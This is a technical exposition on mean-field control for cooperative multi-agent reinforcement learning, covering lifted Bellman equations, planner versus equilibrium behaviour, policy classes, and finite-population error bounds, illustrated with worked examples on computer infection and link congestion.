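| Current state | Share now | Moves to DI | Moves to DS | Moves to UI | Moves to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
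| DI | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| DS | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| UI | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| US | 0.300 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| Next distribution | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.575 | 0.045 | 0.105 |

The bottom row is Φ(μ, h). A single computer in state US could end up in any of the four states, but in an infinite population exactly 32% of the computers will be infected after the step. With 100 computers starting in the same proportions, the number infected averages 32, with a standard deviation of about 4.4.

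The model charges a cost k_D for each defended computer and k_I for each infected one, so the population's average cost is

c(μ) = k_D (μ(DI) + μ(DS)) + k_I (μ(DI) + μ(UI)).

Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. With k_D = 0.1 and k_I = 1, the cost after the step above is 0.405. If no computer had switched, it would have been 0.36, because the infected share would be the same and fewer computers would incur the protection cost. The switch reduces infections only later. If nobody switches again, the infected share two steps further on is 18.9%, compared with 26.0% without the initial switch. This lowers the infection cost at that step by 0.072 per computer, while the extra protection adds 0.045. The planner needs a value function to weigh such delayed effects.

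### The Bellman equation for distributions

Let Q(μ, h) be the best value the planner can get by applying the rule h now and acting optimally afterwards. The derivation of its Bellman equation in Theorem 3.2 of Gu and colleagues is short. The first term of the discounted sum is r(μ, h), which no later decision can change. The remaining terms, divided by γ, are the rewards of the same infinite-horizon problem started from Φ(μ, h). Optimising them gives

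Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ v(Φ(μ, h)).

The planner is free to choose the first rule, so v(μ) is the supremum of Q(μ, h) over h. Substituting this for v gives

Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ sup over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h), h′).

This equation has the same form as the Bellman equation for one agent, but without the expectation over the next state. If the rewards are bounded, each sweep of value iteration multiplies the error by at most γ, as in the one-agent problem, so the equation has exactly one bounded solution. A rule that attains the maximum at every μ is an optimal policy, and it doesn't depend on time.

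Such a rule is not guaranteed to exist, because the planner now chooses from a continuum of rules. Gu and colleagues prove that one exists if γ(2L_P + 1) < 1, where γ is the discount factor and L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. This is a severe restriction. In the computer example, L_P is 0.5, so γ would have to be below 1/2.

The condition is stronger than needed for existence. In Theorem 3.1, Carmona and Laurière assume only that the sets of distributions and actions are compact, that the lifted dynamics are continuous and that the cost is lower semicontinuous (it has no upward jumps in the limit). Finite state and action sets with Lipschitz rewards and transitions meet these assumptions for any γ below 1. The stronger condition of Gu and colleagues is still useful because it makes Q Lipschitz, which helps bound the error of a grid.

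The continuity assumption applies to Φ, not to individual agents, which must jump between states if the state space is finite. The infected share still varies smoothly with I because computers with different private shocks jump at different values of I.

### Why a planner and a selfish agent choose differently

Reducing the population to a single representative agent can easily turn a cooperative problem into a non-cooperative one. If that agent maximises its own reward while taking the population's path as given, the problem is a mean-field game. Carmona and Laurière describe an equilibrium of such a game as a population path and a best response to it, where the population follows that path if everyone adopts the response. In mean-field control, the cooperative problem, the path changes with each policy the planner considers.

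The two differ in a small congestion problem. At each step, every sender chooses between a shared link and a private one. The shared link gives a reward of 1 − m, where m is the fraction of senders using it, and the private link always gives 0.2.

In the game, senders move to the shared link as long as it pays more than 0.2. The equilibrium is m = 0.8, where both links pay 0.2 and nobody gains by switching. The planner instead maximises the average reward,

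m(1 − m) + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.2 + 0.8m − m²,

which is largest at m = 0.4, where it equals 0.36. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 3.6 for the planner and 2.0 for the game, although the agents, links and rewards are the same.

At the planner's optimum, senders on the shared link get 0.6 and those on the private link get 0.2. Anyone on the private link could gain 0.4 by moving. But if a small group moved, the 40% already on the shared link would together lose as much as the group gained. The planner counts that loss, which an individual sender ignores.

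The same example shows why a Q-function over one agent's own state and action is not enough. There is only one state, so the table has two entries, one for each link. Suppose each entry is what a single sender earns on that link while the others stay at m = 0.4. The shared link then has the larger entry, and if everyone followed the table, they would all use that link and earn nothing. At m = 1 the private link has the larger entry. The entries are equal only at m = 0.8, the equilibrium of the game, so the planner's split of 40 to 60 is never the best choice in such a table.

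Adding the current distribution μ as a third argument would not solve the problem, because the entry for one agent's action would still leave out what the other agents do at the same moment. The lifted Q-function includes it, since h prescribes the behaviour of the whole population. Here the state distribution is trivial and h is a single number, the probability of using the shared link, so

Q(h) = 0.2 + 0.8h − h² + 0.9 · 3.6.

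This function peaks at h = 0.4. Citing an earlier result, Gu and colleagues describe the space of distributions over states and actions as the smallest on which dynamic programming works for mean-field control.

If agents did not affect one another, the one-agent table would be enough. The lifted Q-function would be the average of its entries, with weights μ(x)h(x)(u), and the planner could optimise each state separately. This does not hold when agents interact, because the reward from an action depends on how many others take it.

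### What a policy may depend on

So far an agent has used only its current state and the current distribution. Could the planner do better by letting agents use their histories, or by giving different agents different instructions?

Carmona and Laurière compare two classes of policies. Under an open-loop policy, which appeared in the earlier convergence result without a rate, an agent's action depends on its initial randomness and on all past shocks and random draws. Under a closed-loop Markov policy, the action probabilities depend on the agent's current state, the current distribution and, optionally, a random number that the planner draws for the whole population.

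Without common noise or a common draw, a simple argument shows that the two classes reach the same values. Take any open-loop policy and let a_t(x, u) be the fraction of the infinite population that is in state x and takes action u at time t. Now replace it by the rule

h_t(x)(u) = a_t(x, u) / μ_t(x),

with any action probabilities in states that contain nobody. If the two populations have the same state distribution at time t, they now have the same share in every state-action pair. They therefore earn the same average reward and have the same distribution at time t + 1. Since they start with the same distribution, they agree at every step and have the same value.

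For example, suppose half the computers in state US have been infected before and request protection, while the other half have not and do nothing. Letting every computer in US request protection with probability 1/2 has the same effect on the population. Individual computers will have different histories, but rewards and transitions depend only on the current shares. The same argument covers separate instructions for different agents, because the initial randomness can serve as a label. A shared policy can therefore do as well as individual ones when there are infinitely many agents, but with finitely many it may be necessary to single out particular agents.

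With common noise the argument is harder, because an open-loop policy may react differently to different histories of shared shocks that lead to the same current distribution. Motte and Pham proved that the best open-loop and closed-loop values are still equal in a very similar model. Carmona and Laurière proved the stronger result that every open-loop policy, not just the best one, has the same value as some closed-loop policy, and vice versa (Theorem 3.3). Their proof uses the planner's common draw to reproduce, at each time and for each distribution μ, the spread of population-wide decisions that different histories would have led to. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the same correspondence between closed-loop policies and policies of the lifted problem.

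An optimal policy does not need the common draw. The lifted problem is an ordinary decision process, and under the continuity and compactness assumptions it has an optimal policy that chooses one fixed rule for each distribution. The agents may still need their own draws, as the two links show.

| How senders choose a link | Fraction on the shared link | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the private link | 0 | 0.20 |
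| Everyone uses the shared link | 1 | 0 |
| One common draw: all use the shared link with probability 0.4 | 0 or 1 | 0.12 |
| Each sender draws separately, with probability 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Separate draws split the population in the right proportion, whereas a common draw sends everyone to the same link. An open-loop policy could achieve this split without new draws at each step, by permanently assigning every sender whose initial random number is below 0.4 to the shared link. A closed-loop policy has no access to that number, so it needs new draws. Equality between the two classes can therefore fail if the agents must act deterministically.

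Restricting the planner to deterministic rules makes its search much smaller. With four computer states and two actions, there are only 2⁴ = 16 such rules. Carmona and Laurière analyse this restricted problem separately. The best deterministic rule may do much worse than the best randomised one. In the link example, it achieves 0.20 instead of 0.36.

### What "exact" means

The representative-agent problem and the lifted problem describe the same infinite population. For every policy and starting distribution, the representative agent's expected discounted reward equals Σ_t γ^t r(μ_t, h_t), so the best values are equal too. The reformulation is exact in the sense that these equalities have no error term. They follow from adding up probabilities and do not depend on the Lipschitz conditions.

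The lifted problem leaves out the random fluctuations that the exact count problem of Bayraktar and colleagues includes, so it only approximates the problem with N agents. For a fixed policy, propagation of chaos justifies this approximation when N is large.

The link example shows the difference. If N senders each use the shared link with probability 0.4, the actual fraction m is random with variance 0.24/N. The reward contains −m², so fluctuations lower its average, and the expected reward is

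0.36 − 0.24/N.

This is 0.24 with 2 senders and 0.3576 with 100, and it reaches 0.36 only in the limit. The lifted problem gives 0.36 in every case because N does not appear in it.

For the computers, the transition probabilities depend on the current fractions of infected machines but not on the current actions, so given those fractions, Φ is exactly the mean of the next empirical distribution for any N. After a second step, the prediction generally differs from the mean, because the number of new infections depends on the product of the infected and susceptible fractions, and the mean of a product is not the product of the means when the two are correlated. This difference is of order 1/N, while the random fluctuations around the mean are of order 1/√N.

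The limit is exact for every N in one trivial case, when rewards and transitions do not depend on the population. The planner then has N copies of the same one-agent problem, and the average of their best values is the mean-field value for the same starting distribution.

In some uses of mean-field control, there is no finite population to approximate. Carmona and Laurière mention mean–variance portfolio choice, in which an investor cares about the average and the variance of future wealth. The objective depends on the distribution of one investor's possible outcomes, so the lifted formulation describes the actual problem and there is no finite-N error to estimate.

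The error does exist for a population of real agents. Convergence for a fixed policy does not establish how fast the values converge. It also does not establish that the best value over all joint strategies for N agents converges to v(μ), because the best strategy may be different for every N.

### The size of the planner's problem

The lifted problem does not depend on N, but it can still be too large to solve. In the computer example, the problem has seven dimensions, three for the distribution and four for the rule. We estimated earlier that a grid of width ε needs (1/ε)^(|X||U| − 1) points, which is ten million here at ε = 0.1. Each halving of ε multiplies that number by 128.

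The exact count depends on how the planner sets up the grid. Rounding the four state shares to tenths leaves 286 distributions, and rounding the four switching probabilities to tenths leaves 11⁴ = 14,641 rules, which gives 4,187,326 pairs. The earlier figure of 19,448 is smaller because that grid rounds the share of the population in each state-action pair to tenths. If only 10% of the computers are in some state, they must all take the same action on that grid, so their switching probability has to be 0 or 1.

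A planner that knows Φ and r can easily solve a problem of this size on an ordinary computer. It only needs to store v at the 286 distributions and try all 14,641 rules at each, so seventy sweeps of value iteration take about 290 million evaluations. A Q-table learned from experience, however, has to contain all four million distribution-rule pairs.

Whether tenths are fine enough is less clear. In the proof of their Theorem 5.1, Carmona and Laurière bound the error from rounding the distribution after each step and restricting the rules to a grid. Let ε_S and ε_A be the largest distances from any distribution and any rule to the nearest grid point. If every Lipschitz constant in the bound equals 1 and γ = 0.9, the error in Q is at most

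10.9 ε_S + 19 ε_A.

With both distances at 0.1, this bound allows an error of almost 3, while rewards between 0 and 1 give values of at most 10. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would require distances of about 0.003 and, by the formula above, on the order of 10^17 points. The bound covers the worst case, so a coarse grid may do much better in practice.

Bayraktar and colleagues suggest using the distributions that a smaller population of n agents can form as grid points, with n small enough for computation. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the resulting policy is nearly optimal for the infinite-population problem. The planner can also estimate the current distribution from a small sample of the agents.

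The size of the lifted problem still depends on |X| and |U|. If each computer had ten yes-or-no features instead of two, it would have 1,024 possible states, and with two actions the lifted problem would have 2,047 dimensions. Taking the limit moves the exponential growth from the number of agents to the size of one agent's state and action sets. If an agent's state is continuous, like a vehicle's position, the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions, and the planner has to approximate it with histograms, a few summary statistics or a neural network.

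## The error when all agents follow the same policy

For a single policy chosen in advance, propagation of chaos implies that the average value of N agents approaches the mean-field value as N grows. Comparing the best policies of the N-agent and mean-field problems requires a bound that holds for all candidate policies at once. Gu and colleagues prove such a bound in their Theorem 6.3. If all agents follow the same policy and the rewards, transitions and policies are smooth enough, the two values differ by at most a constant divided by √N.

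### The theorem and its assumptions

Let u_N^π(μ) be the average expected discounted reward of N agents that all follow the policy π and start with the empirical distribution μ. Let v^π(μ) be the value of the same policy in the mean-field problem. Both problems start from μ, so there is no initial sampling error.

The theorem measures the distance between two distributions by the sum of the absolute differences of their probabilities. This is the ℓ1 distance, and it is twice the Wasserstein distance if all states are at distance 1 from each other. There are four assumptions:

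- Rewards lie between −R and R, and they change by at most L_r times the combined change in the state and action distributions.
- The transition probabilities change by at most L_P times that combined change.
- At every time step, an agent's action probabilities change by at most L_Π times the change in the state distribution.
- The discount factor satisfies γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1.

Then, for every starting distribution,

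sup over π of |u_N^π(μ) − v^π(μ)| ≤ C/√N.

The constant C does not depend on N, and it grows with the numbers of states and actions like √|X| + √|U|.

One step of the mean-field dynamics can magnify a difference between two distributions by a factor of at most L = (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π). The 1 in the first bracket accounts for agents that stay where they are. The term 2L_P appears because the state distribution affects transitions both directly and through the action distribution. The second bracket accounts for how the policy changes with the distribution.

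### How the error builds up

The proof tracks how the expected distance between the real population and its limit changes from one step to the next. Let δ_t be the largest expected distance at time t over all policies in the class.

At each step the agents first draw their actions independently, so the realised action fractions differ from the expected ones. The ℓ1 error is the largest value of Σ_u f(u)(ν_N(u) − ν̃(u)), where ν̃ contains the expected fractions and f ranges over the 2^|U| functions with values 1 and −1. For each f, the sum is an average of N independent errors with mean zero and size at most 2. A standard inequality for the maximum of many such averages bounds the expected action error by

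√(8 ln 2 · |U|/N).

Moving to the next state then adds three errors.

- Each agent's next state is random even when its action is known. By the same argument, this contributes at most √(8 ln 2 · |X|/N).
- Transitions respond to the realised action fractions instead of the expected ones, which contributes at most L_P times the action error.
- The agents move according to the actions they happened to draw, whereas the limit averages over the policy's action probabilities. This contributes at most another √(8 ln 2 · |X|/N).

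The error already present at time t carries over with a factor of at most L. Altogether,

δ_{t+1} ≤ L δ_t + S, with S = (2√|X| + L_P√|U|) · √(8 ln 2/N).

Since δ_0 = 0, the discounted sum of these errors is at most

Σ_t γ^t δ_t ≤ γS / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

This sum is finite only if γL < 1, hence the discount condition.

It remains to convert distances into rewards. At time t, the average rewards of the two populations differ by at most (R + 2L_r)(1 + L_Π)δ_t, plus L_r times the action error. Summing over time gives

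|u_N^π − v^π| ≤ (R + 2L_r)(1 + L_Π) · γS / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)) + L_r √(8 ln 2 · |U|/N) / (1 − γ).

The last formula in the published proof omits the factor 1 + L_Π, although an earlier line contains it. The omission affects the constant but not the rate.

### How many agents the bound requires

Take four states, two actions, R = 1, L_r = 0.5, L_P = L_Π = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. These are mild interactions and a very short effective horizon of two steps. Then L = 1.2 · 1.1 = 1.32, S = 9.75/√N, and the discounted sum of the δ_t is at most 28.7/√N. The value error is therefore at most

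2 · 1.1 · 28.7/√N + 3.3/√N ≈ 66.4/√N.

The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 once there are about 441,000 agents. (Without the missing factor, the bound would be 60.7/√N and the number about 368,000.) Values in this example lie between −2 and 2, so two of them can never differ by more than 4. The bound is therefore informative only when it is below 4, which requires at least 276 agents.

*Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) obtains a smaller constant for the same comparison. Its bounds on the sampling errors do not contain the factor √(8 ln 2), which is about 2.35, and its growth factor is slightly smaller, at 1 + 2L_P + L_Π(1 + L_P), or 1.31 in the example. (In the main lemma, this formula has a reward or cost constant in place of L_P, but the proof has the right one.) The error bound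 in the example is then 48.1/√N, which falls to 0.1 at about 231,000 agents.

Their bound also grows like √|X| + √|U|, as does the one in the final version of Gu and colleagues' paper. In the acknowledgements, Gu and colleagues thank other researchers for spotting an error in an earlier proof, and correcting that error led to the square roots.

If rewards and transitions do not depend on what fraction of the population takes each action, the bound no longer depends on the number of actions and grows only like √|X|. With the same constants, Mondal and colleagues get 26.9/√N, whereas their general bound would be 169/√N with 100 actions per agent. They could not remove |X| by making rewards and transitions independent of the state distribution, and they infer that states and actions play inherently different roles. However, this is a limit of their proof, and they give no example in which the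 error grows with |X|.

A direct calculation of variances improves the constant further. In ℓ1 distance, the earlier bound for N independent draws from k categories is √((k − 1)/N), which gives 1.73/√N for the states and 1/√N for the actions. State sampling also needs to be counted only once. If the transitions used the expected action fractions, each agent would draw its action and next state together in one independent random step, so there would be a single sampling error. The transitions actually use the realised action fractions, and correcting for this adds L_P/√N. Together these changes reduce S from 9.75/√N to 1.83/√N and the final bound to 12.9/√N.

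The 1/√N rate cannot be improved, because some problems have an error of that order. Suppose each agent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and everyone receives the reward −|m − ½|, where m is the fraction that chose the first action. In the mean-field limit, m is exactly ½ and the value is 0. With N agents, the expected distance of m from ½ is about 0.40/√N at every step, so with γ = 0.5 the value is about −0.80/√N. This problem meets all the assumptions with the constants above.

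| Bound or example | Error | Agents needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, with the missing factor | at most 66.4/√N | 441,000 |
| Mondal and colleagues | at most 48.1/√N | 231,000 |
| Mondal and colleagues, no effect of action fractions | at most 26.9/√N | 72,500 |
| Direct variance calculation | at most 12.9/√N | 16,500 |
| Coin-toss example | about 0.80/√N | 64 |

The reward in the coin-toss example has a kink at m = ½, so deviations in either direction lower it in proportion to their size. Smooth rewards give smaller errors. In the earlier problem of the shared and private links, the reward was quadratic in m and the error was only 0.24/N. The Lipschitz assumption allows both kinds of reward, so a theorem based on it alone has to allow for the larger error of the kinked kind.

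### Which policies the theorem covers

Theorem 6.3 compares only policies that all agents share. Neither side of its inequality covers strategies that give different roles to agents in the same state, although such a strategy may be the best choice for a finite population.

The policies must also react smoothly to the population, and without this assumption the conclusion can fail. Suppose that at each step every agent moves to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, regardless of its action. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Under a shared policy, every agent takes the rewarded action if more than half the agents are in state 1, and the other action otherwise. If exactly half the agents start in state 1, the infinite population stays at one half forever and receives no reward. In a large finite population, random fluctuations put more than half the agents in state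 1 about half the time after the first step, so the average reward per step stays close to ½ as the number of agents grows, instead of approaching 0.

The discount condition makes the smoothness requirement strict. For γ = 0.9, L_Π would have to be below 0.111 even if transitions did not depend on the population. With L_Π = 0.1 and two actions, an action probability can change by at most 0.1 between a population entirely in one state and a population entirely in another, so such policies hardly respond to the distribution.

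Corollary 6.4 of Gu and colleagues moves from individual policies to optimal ones. It assumes that both problems have an optimal policy that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Call these policies π* for the mean-field problem and π̃ for the N agents. Since π̃ is the best shared policy for N agents,

u_N^π̃ ≥ u_N^π* ≥ v^π* − C/√N.

Exchanging the two problems gives the opposite inequality, so the optimal values differ by at most C/√N.

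However, optimal policies often switch abruptly. Suppose one action gives reward m, the fraction of agents in state 1, the other gives 1 − m, and actions do not affect transitions. The best policy takes the first action when m > ½ and the second when m < ½. The action probabilities jump between 0 and 1 at m = ½, so no finite L_Π is large enough. Such jumps are typical when the planner's objective is linear in the action probabilities, because the maximum is then at an extreme point, and a small change in the distribution can move the maximum to a different extreme point.

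On the mean-field side of the corollary, a planner can avoid this problem by fixing its rules in advance. Without common noise, a planner who knows the starting distribution can calculate the whole path μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, … beforehand. It can therefore replace a policy that reacts to the distribution with a timetable that applies the rule h_t at time t, whatever the distribution is. The theorem allows policies to depend on time, and the timetable has the same mean-field value as the original policy, with L_Π equal to zero. N agents can thus come within C/√N of the best mean-field value even if the original optimal policy is discontinuous, provided that γ(2L_P + 1) < 1. In the numerical example, this raises the limit on γ from 0.758 to 0.833.

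The timetable does not help with the other inequality. In a finite population, the best shared policy may react abruptly to random fluctuations, and Theorem 6.3 does not bound the resulting gain. Bounding it requires an argument about the best value itself, and such an argument can also cover joint strategies that give agents different roles.

### Weaker discounting

With L = 1.32, the discount condition rules out any γ above 0.758, or an effective horizon of about four steps. The bound is already too loose to be useful at γ = 0.75, where it is about 6,440/√N and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about four billion agents. At γ = 0.99, the condition would require L_P to be below about 0.005, even under a timetable.

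But convergence itself does not require the condition. The ℓ1 distance between two distributions never exceeds 2, so δ_t cannot grow forever as the recursion suggests. The bound on δ_t takes about log √N / log L steps to reach that ceiling, and discounting reduces the weight of everything after that. If γL > 1, the value error is therefore at most of order

N^(−κ), with κ = log(1/γ) / (2 log L).

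For L = 1.32 and γ = 0.9, κ is 0.19. The values still converge, but reducing this bound tenfold takes about 190,000 times as many agents.

The true error is often much smaller than the bound, because L does not account for any tendency of the agents to forget their past. In the earlier two-state example, where an agent is next in state 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6m, L_P is 0.6 and the condition requires γ < 0.455. But the error in that example stays of order 1/√N at all times, so the values converge at that rate for every γ below 1.

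In other cases the error does shrink at the slow rate. This happens in the earlier example where each agent adopts the majority state among three randomly chosen agents. Suppose half of the agents start in state 1 and the reward is |2m − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous population. The infinite population stays evenly split, so its reward stays at 0. In a finite population, small deviations grow by a factor of 1.5 per step until nearly everyone agrees and the reward is close to 1. This takes a number of steps proportional to log N. If γ is above 2/3, the value error is of order N^(−κ), with 1.5 in place of L in the formula for κ. For γ = 0.9, κ is 0.13, and reducing the actual error tenfold takes about 50 million times as many agents.

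If γ is below 2/3, the error for the same population shrinks at the usual 1/√N rate. The condition of Gu and colleagues would require γ < 1/4 here, because L_P = 1.5. The 1/√N rate therefore does require some limit on γ that depends on how fast errors grow, but their limit is stricter than necessary.

Two results from 2026 avoid a discount condition in different ways. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (2026) considers a fixed number of steps T. The difference between the best finite and infinite values is at most a sum of T terms of the form M_t/√N. In the proof, an error term can grow at each step by the factor

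1 + K_O K_f / (1 − K_f),

where K_f and K_O are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the observations. With K_f = 0.5 and K_O = 1, this factor is 2, so by step 20 the bound on that term is about half a million times its initial size. The horizon is finite, so the sum is too, but the constant may be enormous.

*Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) proves that, for linear-quadratic control problems with common noise, the N-agent problem converges to its limit with constants that do not depend on the length of the horizon. In these problems, states evolve linearly and costs are quadratic. According to the paper, the constants in most earlier results may grow with the horizon, so those results do not cover the case in which the population and the horizon become large together.

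### Adding a constraint

In some cooperative problems the agents must also stay within a cost limit. Mondal and colleagues give the example of a planner with a limited budget who repairs infrastructure after a disaster. The planner maximises the discounted reward subject to a discounted cost of at most zero, where zero stands for the budget limit.

A policy can satisfy the constraint in the limit but violate it with N agents, or the reverse. For any one policy, the reward and cost errors are at most G_R and G_C, both of order 1/√N. Mondal and colleagues therefore require the mean-field cost to be at most −G_C rather than 0, which ensures that the cost with N agents is at most 0.

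To find out how much reward this safety margin gives up, they place the tightened mean-field problem between two N-agent problems, one with the limit 0 and one with the limit −2G_C. Every policy allowed in the strictest problem is also allowed in the middle one, and every policy allowed there is also allowed in the original. If the best N-agent reward is a concave function of the cost limit, a small change in the limit can change the reward only a little. The resulting policy loss is at most

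2G_R + G_C · 4R / (ζ(1 − γ)),

where ζ is the amount of slack, meaning that some policy has an N-agent cost of −ζ or less. The result requires 2G_C < ζ.

A tight budget makes this bound much larger. If reward and cost both have the earlier constants, G_R and G_C are each 48.1/√N. With ζ = 0.5, the result applies only above about 37,000 agents, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires about 75 million.

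The concavity step also needs care. Concavity would follow if the planner could toss one coin at the start to choose which of two policies everyone follows, because reward and cost would then both be averages over the two policies. The shared policies in the theorem do not include a common coin toss, and Mondal and colleagues instead rely on a result from the literature on constrained problems.

### Continuous states and finite grids

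If an agent's state or action is continuous, the planner usually has to divide it into cells as well. Bayraktar and colleagues bound the resulting error under the condition 2γK_f < 1, where K_f is the Lipschitz constant of an agent's next state as a function of its state, action and the population's distribution. For state cells of width ε, the best values before and after rounding differ by at most

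2K_c ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − 2γK_f)),

where K_c is the Lipschitz constant of the cost. The same bound holds for every N and for the infinite population, so a larger population does not need finer cells. If N agents use the optimal policy of the rounded N-agent problem, they lose at most 2/(1 − γ) times this amount. With K_c = 1, K_f = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the loss is at most 32ε, and guaranteeing a loss of 0.1 takes 320 cells on the unit interval. One hundred agents can occupy 320 cells in more than 10^98 ways, even without regard to who is where.

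That number is why the planner needs the coarser grid described earlier, which consists of the distributions that n agents can form. Bayraktar and colleagues bound the planner's loss in the infinite-population problem by a constant times ε + m_n, where m_n is the largest rounding error. If the planner observes only n randomly chosen agents, the expected sampling error M_n replaces m_n. For M cells, m_n is at most M/(2n) and M_n is at most √((M − 1)/n). With four cells and n = 100, these are 0.02 and 0.17, so observing the whole population is much more accurate than sampling it. These bounds apply to approximating the limit problem and do not give a rate in N.

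The Lipschitz condition on the next state must hold for every realisation of the noise, not just on average. It suits models whose states change gradually, such as positions or inventories, but it excludes most tabular models, in which agents jump between separate states.

Bayraktar and colleagues use a deterministic example to show that their condition matters. At each step, every agent adds the population's mean to its own state, and its cost equals its state. If all agents start at 0, all states stay at 0, but if they all start at 1, the states double at each step and the discounted cost is infinite for γ ≥ ½. The example has an unbounded state space, whereas their theorems assume a compact one. It shows how sensitive a value can be to the starting distribution, but it does not give a lower bound on the error from replacing N agents with infinitely many.

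### Long-run averages

Some problems have no natural discount factor, and the planner cares about the average reward or cost per step over an infinite horizon. The discount condition of Theorem 6.3 can't hold here, because L is at least 1 and γ would have to be 1.

The mean-field limit can then be wrong for every population size. Recall the agents that copy the state of a randomly chosen agent, starting from an even split, and let the reward be 4m(1 − m), which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous population. The infinite population earns 1 at every step. With N agents, the expected reward at time t is (1 − 1/N)^t, so the long-run average is 0 for every N. The discounted values still converge:

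1/(1 − γ + γ/N) with N agents, and 1/(1 − γ) in the limit.

For γ = 0.9 and N = 100, they are 9.17 and 10. The approximation is good when the population is much larger than the effective horizon, which is infinite for average rewards.

Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Infinite Horizon Average Cost Optimality Criteria for Mean-Field Control*, prove that the best long-run average cost of N agents, over all joint strategies, converges to that of the infinite population as N grows (Theorem 5). They assume the stronger condition 2K_f < 1, which makes the influence of the starting distribution fade. The best average cost over T steps is then within 2M/T of the best long-run average cost, with the same constant M for all population sizes. It is therefore enough to choose T large and then let N grow, since the T-step problem is known to converge.

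Their Theorem 7 shows that a policy shared by all agents can be nearly optimal. The planner solves the discounted mean-field problem and gives the solution to every agent. For any ε, the long-run average cost is within ε of the best possible if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and N is large enough. Neither theorem provides a rate, so neither determines how large N must be.

Bayraktar and Kara also give an example of two agents that should not behave identically. Each agent chooses its own next state, 0 or 1, and the cost is ½ if they are in the same state and 0 otherwise. If both start in state 0, separate instructions can send them to different states in one step. If both must always use the same action probabilities, whatever their own states, they keep ending up in the same state again. However, a shared policy as defined here can depend on an agent's own state, so the agents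 can toss coins until they separate, which takes two tosses on average, and then stay where they are. Their long-run average cost is then zero, as it is with separate instructions. With discounting, the delay raises the total cost. For γ = 0.5, it is 0.67 under this shared policy and 0.50 with separate instructions.

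## Why convergence for each policy does not settle the best joint strategy

The bounds of Gu and colleagues compare one shared policy in a finite and an infinite population. But the planner of the N-agent problem can choose a different strategy for each N, give different roles to agents in the same state, and correlate their actions. Let V_N(μ) be the best value over all such joint strategies when the N agents start with the empirical distribution μ.

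For large N, V_N is at least about the mean-field value v(μ), because N agents can follow a mean-field timetable, as described earlier. Proving that no joint strategy does much better is harder. Results about a fixed policy are not enough to prove this, because the best strategy for 1,000 agents may have no counterpart in a population of another size.

### Roles and correlations

In the earlier coin-toss example, every agent receives the reward −|m − ½|, where m is the fraction of agents that chose the first of two actions. If each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, the average reward is about −0.40/√N per step. A planner with an even number of agents can instead assign the first action to exactly half of them, which gives a reward of 0. With 100 agents, this raises the average reward by about 0.04 per step. The advantage disappears as N grows, but only at the rate 1/√N.

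Agents with named roles are not exchangeable. The planner can restore exchangeability by shuffling the roles at random before the start. This does not change the agents' average reward, because all agents are alike. *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (2024) uses this argument to show that a planner loses nothing by considering only exchangeable strategies.

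The shuffled agents are still not independent. If exactly half of them take the first action, any two agents' choices have correlation −1/(N − 1). In the earlier formula for the variance of an average, this correlation cancels the term 1/N, so m does not fluctuate, as it would if the agents tossed independent coins.

*Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) therefore distinguishes exchangeable strategies from symmetric independent ones. In a symmetric independent strategy, every agent uses the same randomised policy and draws its action separately, possibly after seeing a shared random draw. For convex problems, in which averaging different agents' strategies does not worsen the outcome, *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* proves that some optimal strategy is symmetric.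 For non-convex problems, it proves only that some optimal strategy is exchangeable. The coin-toss example is non-convex because each agent must choose one of two actions. If agents could choose any number between 0 and 1, and m were the average choice, they could all choose ½ and would not need roles.

De Finetti's theorem suggests why roles and correlations should matter less in large populations. In the limit, only a random choice of distribution remains, and a planner gains nothing from this randomness because they could choose the best distribution directly. This argument is only a heuristic, and it also requires rewards that respond smoothly to the population.

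### When the limit and the maximum do not commute

Without such smoothness, V_N can stay far above v for every N, even if all agents share one policy. Suppose that at the start of each step every agent lands in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, whatever it did before. It then chooses action 0 or 1 and receives a reward of 1 if its action matches the state of the majority, 0 if it does not, and ½ if the population is evenly split.

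Let every agent choose action 1 with probability ½ + s(m − ½), cut off at 0 and 1, where m is now the fraction in state 1. The number s determines how strongly agents react to a small majority. An infinite population is always evenly split, so it earns ½ per step under every policy. A finite population almost always has a majority, which agents can exploit when s is large.

| Agents | Reward with s = 1 | Reward with s = 100 | Reward with the best s for this N |
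|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.540 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 10,000 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5004 | 0.540 | 0.9996 |
| Infinite population | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For each fixed s, the reward converges to ½ as N grows, as propagation of chaos predicts. But a planner that raises s along with N earns almost 1. Taking the maximum over s before the limit in N therefore gives 1, while taking the limit first gives ½.

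The reward in this example jumps at m = ½. If it were Lipschitz, a strategy that reacts to fluctuations of size 1/√N could gain only O(1/√N) in any one step. Any general theorem therefore has to assume continuity, and its proof must still cover every joint strategy over many steps.

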